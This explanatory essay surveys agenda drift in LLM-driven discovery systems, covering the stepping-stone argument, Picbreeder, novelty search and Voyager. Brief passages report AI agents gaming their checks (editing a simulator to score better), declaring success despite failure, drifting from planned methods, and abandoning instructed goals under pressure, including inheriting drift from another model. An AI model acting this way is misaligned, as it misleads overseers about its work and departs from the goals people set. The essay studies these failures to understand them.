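# Agenda drift in LLM-driven automated discovery systems: what the systems did when they set their own directions

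## What sets the direction of an automated discovery system, and what counts as drift

An automated discovery system is a program that repeatedly proposes something to try, tries it and judges the result. It may try a task in a video game, a programming puzzle, a robot controller or a machine-learning experiment. Since 2023 researchers have built many of these systems around large language models (neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage) and have let the model choose much of what to try next. A system's agenda is the sequence of tasks, questions or designs it chooses.

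A program that sets its own agenda may move away from anything its designers care about. That change may also prove useful, because valuable discoveries sometimes come from earlier work that looked nothing like them. Telling these two outcomes apart in a given run requires knowing what changes an agenda and which of several different events people mean by "drift."

### Five rounds of a small system

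Suppose an engineer builds a discovery system to find a paper glider that flies far. The system has four parts. The proposer is a language model that writes the next design as a list of folds. The executor simulates folding and throwing the design. The judge decides whether to keep the result. The archive stores earlier designs and their flights, and the proposer receives a copy of it before each proposal. The engineer supplies a plain dart that flies 8 metres, and sets the judge to keep a design if it flies further than any before it, or if it seems new and worthwhile compared with the archive.

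In round one the proposer widens the wings, and the glider flies 11 metres. In round two it widens them again, and the glider flies 11.2 metres. In round three it adds a fold at the nose, which moves the weight forward, and the glider reaches 14 metres. In round four it bends one wingtip upwards. The glider covers only 6 metres, but it curves back towards the thrower, and the judge keeps it as something new. In round five, with that curve in the archive, the proposer designs a glider to land at the thrower's feet, and the glider lands there.

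The engineer never asked for a glider that comes back. The other parts of the system contributed as much to this change of direction as the proposer did. If the judge had scored only distance, the system would have discarded the bent wingtip, and round five would probably have produced another wing or another nose. The step from round four to round five is an example of the outer loop, the cycle in which finished and evaluated results influence what the system proposes next. Most systems also have an inner loop, in which the executor retries a design that failed to fold. The inner loop affects how well the system carries out a proposal, but not which proposal follows.

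Current research loops have the same structure. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes one that runs on a language model alone and tries to improve the training of another, small language model. In each phase, the model writes a hypothesis, tests changes to the code, records what worked and what failed, and carries that record into the next phase. The error measure (bits per byte on held-out text, where lower is better) fell from about 1.069 to about 1.01 after the first phase. In recent frameworks, according to *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), coding agents carry much of the research history in their own long-running sessions, so the archive need not be a separate database.

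### What the language model adds, and what the designers fix

Before language models, a designer who wanted a program to choose its own tasks had to write a formula for a good task, and these formulas failed in predictable ways. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that picks tasks by learning progress, meaning how fast its success rate is changing. The agent can rearrange silverware forever, because each slightly new configuration is something it can still learn. A formula that rewards novelty has the same problem, since a program can satisfy it with endless trivial variations.

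Their remedy was to ask a language model which tasks people would find interesting. A language model used this way is an interestingness judge. It has learned from text in which people write about what interests and bores them, so it has a rough prior about human interest that nobody has to specify. The same prior also guides a language model used as a proposer. When asked for the next glider, it will suggest changes to the wings or nose long before a different colour of paper.

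The *OMNI* experiments also show how much people still decided. In the first test, set in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the researchers mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 "boring" ones, such as collecting some larger number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. They wrote a prompt asking for "as many interestingly different skills as possible", gave the model worked examples of choosing, and multiplied the sampling weight of any task it labeled boring by 0.001. Agents trained this way did better than agents that sampled tasks uniformly or by learning progress alone. However, the language model was choosing from a list that people had written, and it succeeded partly because its judgments about which tasks were boring matched theirs.

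Designers usually fix at least the prompt, the starting code, the permitted tools and the scoring. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about what its system may and may not change. The system runs experiments on how a simulated four-legged robot can learn to walk between obstacles. The sensor, the walking controller, the physics, the obstacle density during training, the core network and the scoring formula stay fixed. The system may change the training method (within the scope of each line of research), the rewards, the auxiliary parts of the network and the analysis tools.

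They also measured how much stored human preferences change the directions such a loop picks. One component stores a single researcher's preferences and answers questions at the four points where the loop picks a direction. In an ablation, the team ran eleven lines of research once with this component (45 experiments) and once with it removed (34). The two runs could not be told apart by their scores, and the best trained controller came from the run without the component. But five experiments in the run with the component tried correcting a finished controller at the moment of use, and none did in the other run. A different researcher operated each run, so the operator may account for some of this difference. Still, it suggests that an agenda can change considerably while the score stays about the same, and that someone watching only the score would miss the change.

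### Agenda drift

Agenda drift is a change during a run in what the system pursues, away from what its designers asked for or would find worthwhile. These two standards can conflict. An engineer who asked for a glider that flies far might be delighted with one that comes back, so a system that switched to returning gliders would have drifted by the first standard but perhaps not by the second.

Whether a system has drifted depends on who is judging it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines an open-ended system, one that keeps producing new and interesting things, relative to an observer. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The output is novel if, for any *t* and any later *T*, some still later item has a larger expected error. It is learnable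 if the expected error for a given item falls as *t* grows. A system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable. A television showing static is not open-ended, because once an observer has learned that the picture is random, nothing further surprises them. The definition accounts for what is interesting only through the observer's choice of error measure, so two observers can watch the same run and correctly reach different verdicts.

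Researchers use the word for at least four kinds of event, which the glider system can illustrate:

- The topic changes: a run that began with distance ends with gliders that return to the thrower.
- The system repeats one family of tasks: forty proposals in a row alter the wing width by a millimetre.
- The system changes its limits or tools while the topic stays put: still seeking distance, it edits the simulator to throw harder.
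- The output fails to answer its own stated question: a write-up about nose weight reports flights in which only the wings changed.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, call changes of topic "research goal drift". In their illustration, an agent assigned to study the theoretical limits of language-model reasoning ends up working on prompt-engineering benchmarks after a series of steps that each looked reasonable. They propose an alarm that compares every new query with the original question and goes off when the similarity drops too low. This is a form of distance from the initial goal, a measure of how much a later task differs from the starting goal. Researchers usually compute it from text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text is about).

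The alarm does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, so Wang and colleagues add a further check. A change is legitimate if accumulated evidence shows that the original question was ill-posed, and degenerate if the new question merely fits the direction the search was already taking. They report no experiments on the alarm or the check. The check also seems too strict for discovery systems. Nothing in the first four rounds showed that distance was a bad goal for a glider. The returning glider was also worth having, but under their rule the switch to it would count as degenerate.

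In the robot study, Zhang and colleagues use "drift" to mean nearly the opposite. Their earlier loop settled into making small refinements to its current best configuration and stopped testing the hypotheses that had motivated the experiments. An alarm based on similarity to the starting goal would never go off, because every proposal stays close to that goal. Detecting this kind of drift requires measuring how varied recent proposals are.

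Their new loop has to write down a prediction and a threshold for failure before each experiment, and cannot edit either afterwards. In both runs, the loop rejected about three quarters of its own hypotheses (20 of 27 and 19 of 27), and in one line of research it recorded a gain of 2.6 points as a failure because it had predicted 3. The team concludes that structure alone prevents drift, which is probably too strong, since they ran no comparison without the structure. The runs were also short, with 45 and 34 experiments spread over eleven lines of research, or about four and three in a row on each line. The loop might still drift into fine-tuning over a longer series, such as forty experiments.

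Only changes of topic and repetition concern the agenda itself, because only they alter which tasks appear in the sequence. A system that throws its gliders harder is still pursuing distance, and one that misreports an experiment on nose weight still set out to study nose weight. Neither fault would show up in an ordered list of the system's stated tasks.

Both faults still matter to anyone judging relevance, because they make the record differ from what happened. A 30-metre flight at double the throwing speed is no evidence about the glider. And anyone who compares the stated question with the original goal, by reading or with embeddings, is measuring the relevance of work that the system did not do. *Agon* (2026), on a large automated research system, describes experiments that continue with a method other than the planned one, a mismatch that can be found only by comparing the code with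 the plan. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, found the same "implementation drift" in their own attempts at automated research, along with a tendency to declare success despite obvious failure.

Faults of this kind can also lead to agenda drift later, through the archive. If the 30-metre flight is archived, the next proposals will imitate that glider. Work on a related problem offers some indirect evidence of how language models handle a bad record. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to deviate over time from a goal in its instructions. They gave agents a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising emissions, then sent messages urging them to pursue profit. One score measures how far the share of the budget spent on the right stocks fell compared with an undisturbed run, so a fall from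 80% to 60% scores 0.2. All four models, which date from 2024, drifted to some extent.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when those models took over from an older one that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the settings. This result is at best suggestive for discovery systems, because a trading history differs from an archive of designs. The measurement cannot be used on discovery systems because it needs a baseline. In the investment fund, the instructions determine what the agent should buy, so its purchases can be compared against them. A discovery system must choose its own direction, and there is no undisturbed run that contains the right choices.

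### Four questions to ask of a run

Readers can't tell from the output alone whether a system set its own direction. They also need to know who wrote the goal, whether results fed back into later proposals, how long the run lasted, and who selected the published examples. The same questions apply to a Minecraft agent from 2023 and a research agent from 2026.

The user and the system often both contribute to the goal, in varying degrees. *AutoResearch* (2026) notes that existing research systems often start from an idea, objective or task that the user provides, though some newer ones generate their own hypotheses. The starting materials also influence the direction. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave their paper-writing system working code and one or two seed ideas per run, and had it generate about 50 more. If most of those 50 ideas modify the code provided, that is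 better explained by the code than by the system's preferences.

Feedback from results also affects a system's direction, though it is easy to overlook. The survey *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) distinguishes pipelines that go from question to manuscript, closed-loop systems in which observed outcomes shape the next hypothesis, and systems that a person steers along the way. A pipeline that starts afresh on each run doesn't develop an agenda, however many times it runs. In their experiments, Lu and colleagues generated ideas without waiting for evaluations of the finished papers to enter the archive. This saved time, and they saw no drop in average review scores. But the outer loop was open, because an idea could respond to earlier ideas but not to how those had turned out. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that keeps storing papers without changing its hypotheses,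 so its loop is closed in form only. A reasonable test for a closed loop is whether the next proposal would have been different if the last result had come out the other way.

Drift is a change over time, so a judgment about it can depend on how long the system is observed. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. It keeps showing new abilities for about a month of training and then levels off, so someone who watched for only a week would have called it open-ended without qualification. A short run can also make a detour look unproductive by ending before the detour has had time to lead anywhere. The useful unit of length is a turn of the outer loop. If a system generates fifty ideas in one batch, with no results in between, that counts as one turn however many hours it takes.

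The reports also differ in how they selected what to present. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 anecdotes of AI systems doing surprising things, 16 of them new accounts from the scientists involved. They say they curated the set and mostly left out staged demonstrations. The collection shows that such things happen but not how often, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd occurred. *The AI Scientist* presents ten papers selected from the 290 that its runs completed. The robot study highlights three findings whose chain of reasoning is easy to trace, but it also tabulates every experiment, so readers can check the choice. Trehan and Chopra reported all four of their attempts, of which three failed and one produced a paper that a venue for AI-written research accepted.

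## The stepping-stone argument and the experiments behind it

Bending the wingtip in the glider example cut the flight distance by more than half, but it led to a glider that comes back. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who worked together on AI at the University of Central Florida, believe that ambitious discoveries usually happen this way. They argue that a search that judges every step by how close it is to the goal will discard many of the steps it needs. If they are right, a discovery system that never drifts will miss things worth finding. Their argument grew out of a website where people bred pictures.

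### Picbreeder and the car

Picbreeder opened to the public in August 2007. A visitor saw 15 small images, each drawn by its own small neural network, which computed the brightness and colour of every point from that point's coordinates. The visitor clicked on the images they liked, and the program mutated the networks behind them and drew 15 offspring. After some rounds, the visitor could publish an image. Any other visitor could then branch it, or start breeding from it instead of from random images. Mutation sometimes added new parts to a network, so a long chain of branching could produce much more complicated pictures than one person would have the patience to breed.

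*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) reports over 7,500 published images after three years, 88.1% of which users had bred from an earlier published image. A session lasted about 20 generations on average, but the average image came from about 151 generations because its ancestry ran through nearly ten earlier sessions.

Stanley himself found a car while breeding alien faces. He recounts in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, the slides of a talk, that he branched an alien face because he wanted more of them. Over the following generations, its eyes moved down and turned into wheels. If he had been looking for a car, he would never have picked the alien, which looks nothing like one. He also says that he would not have bred the alien himself, so he depended on a stranger with different tastes. In an article by UCF (2015), his university, he said, "None of this theory would exist if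 I hadn't bred that car."

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the claim that ambitious results have ancestors that do not resemble them. In his slides, Stanley gives a teapot, a skull, a penguin and a butterfly as examples, and concludes that stepping stones "almost never resemble the final product". Stanley and Lehman extend the claim to human history in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, their book for general readers. Jazz and blues led to rock and roll in the late 1940s, but nobody in the early twentieth century could have predicted this, and nobody was trying to bring it about. In a review of the book, de Vladar makes a milder claim that is much easier to defend, that people cannot always anticipate the stepping stones.

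The next premise is that measured progress towards the goal misleads. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses the example of a Chinese finger trap. Someone whose fingers are stuck has to push them together before they can come out, so a score that rewards pulling them apart rewards the wrong move. The paper calls a problem deceptive when following the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. Two-legged walking is another example. Among simulated robots that can't yet walk, a score for distance travelled favours the one that falls furthest, and falling further is probably not a step towards walking. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the goal, the less the score helps in choosing a direction.

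Lehman and Stanley conclude from this that a search should keep what is new or interesting, whether or not it looks like progress. Nobody can recognise the right stepping stones in advance, but anything that behaves in a new way might be one, so novelty serves as a proxy. They argue that such a search won't wander forever, because the physical world limits what can happen and a search that starts with simple controllers will use up the simple behaviours early. After a robot has found several ways to fall over, it can only do something new by staying upright for a while.

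I would expect most readers to accept some version of the two premises, but the conclusion needs more than they provide.

Even if a score is misleading, novelty may not be a better guide, since both could do no better than chance. Only experiments that compare the two can show whether novelty works better.

### Distance from the initial goal

Woolley and Stanley (2011) write in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* that there is no prior reason to expect a measure of distance to the goal to have a useful relationship to the stepping stones. For a discovery system, this means that distance from the initial goal is a poor measure of a task's relevance.

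With text embeddings, the usual measure is

*d* = 1 − cos(*e*(*g*), *e*(*x*)),

where *g* is the goal, *x* is the item and *e* gives the embedding of each. The cosine of two embeddings is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. So *d* is 0 if the two embeddings point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the goal is a picture of a car, with the embedding (1, 0). (The embeddings here are invented, and real ones have hundreds or thousands of numbers.) A picture of a car seat has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and an alien face has (0, 1). All three embeddings have length 1. The dot product of the goal and the car seat is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so *d* = 0.2. The dot product of the goal and the alien face is 0, so *d* = 1.

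Neither number measures whether the picture is valuable. The alien face is a stepping stone to the car if someone breeds it until its eyes become wheels, but it leads nowhere if everyone ignores it. Either way *d* = 1, because the formula contains only the goal and the item, and the item's value depends on what people do with it later. Likewise, the car seat at *d* = 0.2 could be one step from a car or the first of forty nearly identical seats.

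Items far from the goal are not necessarily promising. In his slides, Stanley calls the space of possible images "desolate" because almost every random network produces a meaningless pattern. Such a pattern may be as far from a car as the alien face is. So even if every stepping stone were far from the goal, nearly everything far from the goal could still be worthless. The defensible claim is that an item's distance from the goal, whether large or small, is weak evidence of its value. Distance still indicates whether the topic has changed, and it may be a good guide to value when the goal is close and only fine-tuning remains.

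### Stepping stones, prerequisites and three tests

A stepping stone differs from a prerequisite in that nobody knew beforehand that it would lead to the goal. Anyone who has read the rules of Minecraft knows that a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine diamond, so a designer can put the pickaxe into a curriculum. Lehman and Stanley describe researchers who train robots this way, through graded tasks that each build on the last, and object that the method works only if the designer already knows the steps.

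A stepping stone that nobody could have foreseen can later become a known requirement. In OSV's interview *What if our objective-driven culture is stifling our creativity?*, Stanley discusses why vacuum tubes had to come before computers. Engineers first used the tubes in radio and telephone equipment, where nobody could have seen them as progress towards a computer. Today, anyone planning to build an early electronic computer would list them as a part. So a system that makes an iron pickaxe before it looks for diamond provides no evidence for the stepping-stone argument, even though a pickaxe doesn't resemble a diamond, because the system is following a known recipe.

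Three tests help to decide whether a given case supports the argument:

- Ancestry: do the best results descend from items that looked unpromising or unlike them?
- Removal: do results get worse if researchers take away the archive of such items?
- Prediction: does an item's distance from the goal, or its current score, fail to predict its later value?

The ancestry test is the easiest to check but provides the weakest evidence, because any system that starts with simple things and ends with complicated ones will pass it to some degree. The removal test can show that the archive caused the improvement, but not which items mattered. The prediction test requires a record of the items that led nowhere, which few researchers publish.

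Picbreeder is a partial exception, because Secretan and colleagues reported averages over all published images. They counted 763 top-rated images, meaning those with at least three user ratings and an average of 3.0 or more. These had 0.37 top-rated children each, against 0.09 for images in general, but the difference may come entirely from more people branching them. The front page displayed top-rated images, and an average of 1.09 users branched each one, against 0.27 for images in general. Both groups therefore had about one top-rated child for every three users who branched them. This is a rough calculation from averages, and one user could branch an image several times. Most top-rated images did not have a top-rated parent, so allowing users to branch only top-rated images would have ruled out many of the best results.

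### Aiming at images that Picbreeder had already found

Woolley and Stanley tested the premise about measured progress more directly. They took six images that people had bred on Picbreeder and made each one the target of an automated search. The search used the same kind of network and the same mutation code as the website. It chose parents by how closely they matched the target, comparing the brightness at each of 128 × 128 points and the change in brightness between neighbouring points. The population was 150, compared with 15 on the website, and each run could last up to 30,000 generations.

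| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations when successful | Generations on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 1 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 |

The skull took 74 generations of 15 images on Picbreeder, or about 1,100 images. Automated runs could each try up to 4.5 million images, but none came close to reproducing it. Successful runs on other images produced more complex networks than the originals. The original crescent needed 7 functions and 7 connections, while the re-evolved ones averaged about 20 and 26. Woolley and Stanley think this happens because a similarity score rewards small corrections to individual parts of the picture. Each correction adds a little more structure, and the search never finds the simple rule that would draw the whole picture.

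A bad similarity score could also explain the failures, so they tested that possibility. They gave the search the correct network structure for the simple pattern, so that it had to find only the five connection weights, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They then looked at the lineages and found that the eye's ancestors look nothing like an eye for roughly the first seven generations. The skull's ancestors resemble a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A more accurate similarity score would have penalised these images even more heavily, so they argue that improving the score would make matters worse.

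This is good evidence that closeness was a bad guide for that search, but weaker evidence about searching without a goal. Picbreeder's users found that particular skull once, without setting out to breed it, and would almost certainly not find it again if the whole website restarted from the beginning. Woolley and Stanley concede that even a person could hardly re-evolve it from scratch. They reply that Picbreeder reliably produces interesting images of some kind, and that this is the achievement to explain. That seems right, but it means the experiment compares finding one chosen image with finding any of a great many good ones, so it is less useful to an engineer who needs one particular thing.

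The failure also depends on the search method. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that later researchers had more success with Picbreeder images as targets. Quality-diversity search, which keeps good examples of many different kinds, helped. Gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's weights at once to reduce the error, worked well if researchers fixed the network's structure beforehand, so closeness to the target was evidently a good enough guide for that method.

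### Ignoring the goal in a maze

Lehman and Stanley built an algorithm, novelty search, that puts their conclusion into practice. It scores each candidate by how different its behaviour is from what the search has already seen. The score is the average distance to the *k* most similar earlier behaviours:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the *i*-th nearest neighbour of *x* among the current population and an archive of past behaviours. Candidates with high scores become parents, and those above a threshold also enter the archive. The goal plays no part except to stop the run when some candidate happens to reach it.

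Their main test used a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends that lead close to the exit. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing near the exit. Novelty search rewarded them for finishing where no robot had finished before. A third version gave every robot a random score. All three versions used the same mutation method and settings, and each had 40 runs of up to 250,000 trials.

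In the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, goal-seeking in 3 (4 in a later passage of the paper), and random scoring in 4. Closeness to the exit was therefore about as useful as no information, a result that clearly passes the prediction test for this maze. In an easier maze, novelty search and goal-seeking both succeeded every time, but goal-seeking took about three times as many trials, averaging 56,334 against 18,274 for novelty search.

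They also ran something close to a removal test by limiting the archive to the 250 most recent entries. Novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, with no significant change in speed, so it needed a reward for novelty but not a complete record of the past. This algorithm uses the archive only to measure novelty and takes parents from the current population. In Picbreeder, the parents come from the archive, so this result reveals little about what would happen if users there could no longer reach old images.

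In another variation, Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behaviour only by its final distance from the exit, so two robots at opposite ends of the maze counted as the same if they were equally far from it. Novelty search then succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. The measure had merged dead ends with useful places at the same distance from the exit. The embedding distance *d* merges unlike items in the same way.

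### Three objections

One objection is that the argument rests on successful lineages. Stanley started with an image of a car and looked backwards, and his slides add other striking images. Nobody picked unpromising images at random and followed them forwards to see how many led anywhere. This objection doesn't apply to the maze results, which count every run. *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) also looks at whole populations, comparing the ancestry of simulated modular robots under three algorithms. One of these, MAP-Elites, is a quality-diversity method that divides the possible designs into cells and keeps the best design in each. The ancestors under MAP-Elites covered more of the search space, and a simple model could predict a run's final performance from the variety and quality of its ancestors.

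That is better evidence than a collection of lineages, though part of the prediction may simply reflect good ancestors having good descendants. *Quality and Diversity in Evolutionary Modular Robotics* (2020) reports a contrary result, in which a search for a single objective reached the same quality as MAP-Elites on a locomotion task. MAP-Elites explored many more body shapes but did not produce better walkers on that task.

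Lehman and Stanley deliberately chose a maze that would mislead a goal-seeking search, and critics can also object to that choice. They explain that the dead ends are there to model deceptive problems, and they warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than goal-seeking. But their argument depends on ambitious problems in general resembling the hard maze, and their evidence for this is weaker. They tested both methods on a two-legged robot in a physics simulation, a standard problem not designed around dead ends. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for goal-seeking, and its best robot walked 13.7 metres against 6.8. This is a real advantage, but much smaller than in the hard maze, where novelty search succeeded in 39 runs and goal-seeking in 3.

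Removing two of the maze's outer walls did more to weaken the case for novelty search. Robots could now end each run somewhere new by wandering into empty space, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and goal-seeking in 2, which is not a significant difference. Novelty search's earlier success had therefore depended partly on the walls and partly on the researchers' decision to treat a robot's final position as the behaviour worth varying. A system that proposes tasks in words has fewer constraints of this kind, which is one reason to add an interestingness judge.

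The most serious objection for language-model systems seems to be that people did the selecting in Picbreeder. Woolley and Stanley reply that users had no special foresight, since those who arrived wanting a particular image often found the website frustrating. This answers the suggestion that people secretly steered towards the car, but people also contributed judgment. They could see a face in a few curved lines and decide that it was worth keeping. Stanley was even looking for alien faces when he found the car, and he was willing to give them up when something better appeared. Picbreeder had no overall goal, but it still relied on all of this judgment.

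### Picbreeder without people

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They mostly used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session the model saw 100 images from the archive, chose one to branch from or started afresh, bred images for 20 generations and published a result with a title. Other instances of the model rated the images. The team gave the models no target. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the team repeated each setting six times.

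They compared the resulting archives with the human one and with an archive produced by random choices. Recall, which used embedding distances like *d*, measured how well an archive covered 1,824 common objects. The model bred recognisable things nearly as well as people did, scoring 0.087 to their 0.089, while random choice scored 0.080. But the model's archive was hardly more varied than the random one. On visual variety, people scored 0.681, the model 0.614 and random choice 0.612. On the variety of what the images depicted, the scores were 0.730, 0.696 and 0.692.

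The reason appears to be repetition. The model's archives contained dozens of slight variations on the same form, such as a fox or a fishbone. It kept branching from the same few images, even when Earle and colleagues replaced some of its selections within a session with random ones. Replacing a quarter of them increased both kinds of variety and left recall steady, but more randomness made the images less recognisable. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with what Earle and colleagues describe as deeper perfectionist fixations.

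The software still offered an archive, free branching and no overall goal, the conditions that the stepping-stone argument recommends, but these were not enough to reproduce the human results. Part of what was missing may be the variety of people. When Earle and colleagues gave the model 1,000 different written personalities, one drawn at random for each session, visual variety rose to 0.665 and the variety of what the images depicted rose to 0.734, slightly above the human score. However, the gain is hard to interpret because noisy and uninterpretable patterns made up 10 to 20% of these archives, and the team suspects that the captioning models misdescribed such images.

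Both archives contain a car, and Earle and colleagues traced the published ancestors of each. The human lineage goes from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. The model's lineage goes from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car. The team picked these two lineages, so the examples can't establish how often either pattern occurs. They do show that a car can have more than one ancestry, and that several ancestors in the model's lineage already had to do with cars. An alarm based on *d* would probably have stayed silent for most of the model's path and gone off on the human one. The team did not run a version without the archive, so the removal test has yet to be done for Picbreeder, with people or with models.

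## Voyager: choosing tasks in Minecraft

The language models that evolved pictures for Earle and colleagues explored a space that nobody had mapped, whereas Voyager plays Minecraft, a video game that people know far better. Players break up a three-dimensional world block by block and turn the materials into tools, food and buildings. The game sets no final goal, but players have documented its recipes, and GPT-4, the OpenAI model that chose Voyager's tasks, had already learned a good deal about them. This makes Voyager a useful case for distinguishing stepping stones from prerequisites.

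*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses three copies of GPT-4. The first proposes the next task. The second writes a short program to make the game character carry it out, with up to four attempts. The third, the critic, reads the character's status and decides whether the attempt succeeded. One archive lists completed and failed tasks for the copy that proposes tasks, and another, the skill library, stores the programs that worked for the copy that writes code.

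### How Voyager picked its next task

The proposer's prompt starts with a goal, to "discover as many diverse things as possible", and adds that the player wants to accomplish many diverse tasks and become the best Minecraft player in the world. It then describes the character's situation, including its inventory and the blocks and creatures nearby, and lists the completed and failed tasks, with the failed ones labeled as too hard. GPT-4 has to reason briefly and then name one task. The outer loop is closed because the result of one task can change the next proposal.

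The prompt also includes notes written by a cheaper model, GPT-3.5. It generates five to ten questions about the current situation and answers them using relevant pages from a Minecraft wiki. Wang and colleagues supplied sample questions, such as how to make a wooden pickaxe, why a stone pickaxe is better than a wooden one, and how to obtain diamond ore. The samples follow most of the game's tool progression in order.

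GPT-4 does not receive all of this from the start. The appendix gives a schedule that adds information as the character completes tasks:

| Completed tasks | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | Position, equipment, nearby blocks and a shortened inventory |
| 5 | Nearby creatures |
| 7 | Full inventory |
| 10 | Type of terrain and other recently seen blocks |
| 15 | Health, hunger, time of day and the question-and-answer notes |

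The shortened inventory covers only logs, planks, sticks, crafting tables, furnaces, dirt, coal, pickaxes, swords and axes. These are roughly the items involved in making the first few tools, so a model that sees little else is unlikely to suggest fishing. Wang and colleagues say that the schedule makes exploration begin with basic skills, so they, as well as GPT-4, decided how each run would begin.

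### What people ruled out

The prompt lists eight rules after the goal. One requires tasks in a fixed form, such as "Craft" or "Mine" followed by a number and an item. Under another, the next task should be novel and interesting, and the player should look for rare resources, upgrade tools and equipment, and not keep doing the same thing. The prompt allows repetition only when the player needs more materials for something harder. If Voyager rarely repeated itself, this rule was part of the reason.

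The strictest rule in the prompt tells GPT-4 to avoid all placing, building, planting and trading tasks. The stated reason is that the player's status is not enough to verify them. The version of GPT-4 available to the team could read text but not images, so the critic could count planks in an inventory but could not see whether a wall was straight. This limitation removed a large part of the game from the agenda. Another rule forbids shelters, even at night, because the player wants to explore. The player had little need for shelter anyway, since it came back to life with its inventory intact whenever it died.

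These rules fit awkwardly with the project's ambitions. In NVIDIA's article about Voyager, *A Mine-Blowing Breakthrough*, co-author Jim Fan describes wanting an agent that could do "open-ended, even creative things". Voyager did build a house and a portal to another part of the game when people either looked at its work and criticised it or broke the job into smaller steps. The ban on building therefore reflects what the system could check by itself, and the lack of building projects is not evidence of which tasks GPT-4 would choose without it.

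### What it collected

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, for 160 prompting iterations each. An iteration appears to be one round of writing and running code. A task can take up to four rounds, so each run would have included between 40 and 160 tasks. Voyager collected 63, 58 and 67 different items in the three runs, for a reported average of 63.

For comparison, the team adapted AutoGPT, a program that splits a large goal into subgoals, and asked it to explore and get as many items as possible. Voyager found 3.3 times as many items, or 3.1 times as many in the journal version (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). It also reached each level of tool much sooner. The table gives the average iteration at which each version first made a tool of that material. All three runs succeeded unless noted.

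| Tool | Voyager | Voyager without skill library | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 6 | 7 | 92 |
| Stone | 11 | 9 | 94 |
| Iron | 21 | 29 | 135 |
| Diamond | 102 (1 of 3 runs) | None | None |

Voyager gets the question-and-answer notes only after completing fifteen tasks, and it can complete at most eleven by iteration 11. So on average it made stone tools before it had any help from the wiki.

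The item lists also show how similar the three agendas were. Thirty items appear in all three runs, nearly half of a typical collection. Every run ended with a full set of iron armour, an iron sword, an iron pickaxe and a shield, as one would expect given the prompt's request for better equipment. Many of the differences reflect the terrain. In the run that crossed a desert and a bamboo jungle, the agent collected cactus, green dye, bamboo and scaffolding. In a run through snowy country, it picked up a snowball. The agent found a diamond only in the third run, and made it into a sword.

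This record shows what Voyager obtained, and only indirectly what it set out to do, because a character digging for iron also picks up dirt and granite. Wang and colleagues do not print the tasks in order, so readers can't count repeated proposals or see how the agenda changed after a failure. Five programs from the skill library show individual tasks, including catching five fish, filling a bucket with water and mining ten blocks of a stone found deep underground. One is named "smeltFiveRawIronV2", which suggests that Voyager took on that task at least twice.

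### Impossible tasks and mistaken verdicts

Voyager occasionally proposed tasks that were impossible to complete. Wang and colleagues give the examples of a copper sword and a copper chestplate, neither of which was in the game at the time. The game did have copper ingots, as well as iron swords and chestplates, so a model instructed to upgrade its equipment could easily combine the two. I would not call this agenda drift, because a copper sword would have served the stated goal if it had existed, but it shows that GPT-4 was partly extrapolating from patterns in the recipes, sometimes wrongly.

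The critic made mistakes too. It sometimes failed to recognise that spider string in the inventory meant the character had beaten a spider. An error like this can change the agenda, because Voyager then lists the task as too hard. The opposite error is also possible. The critic's prompt counts a full hunger bar as proof that the character has eaten the food, so a character that was never hungry would pass. Wang and colleagues don't report how often either error happened. Even so, having the critic helped a lot, since the number of items fell by 73% when they removed it.

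The critic's prompt also contains a worked example about planting a wheat seed, a task the proposer's prompt forbids. The team may have added the ban after seeing GPT-4 propose such tasks. If so, the published agenda is narrower than the one GPT-4 first produced.

### What the curriculum ablations compared

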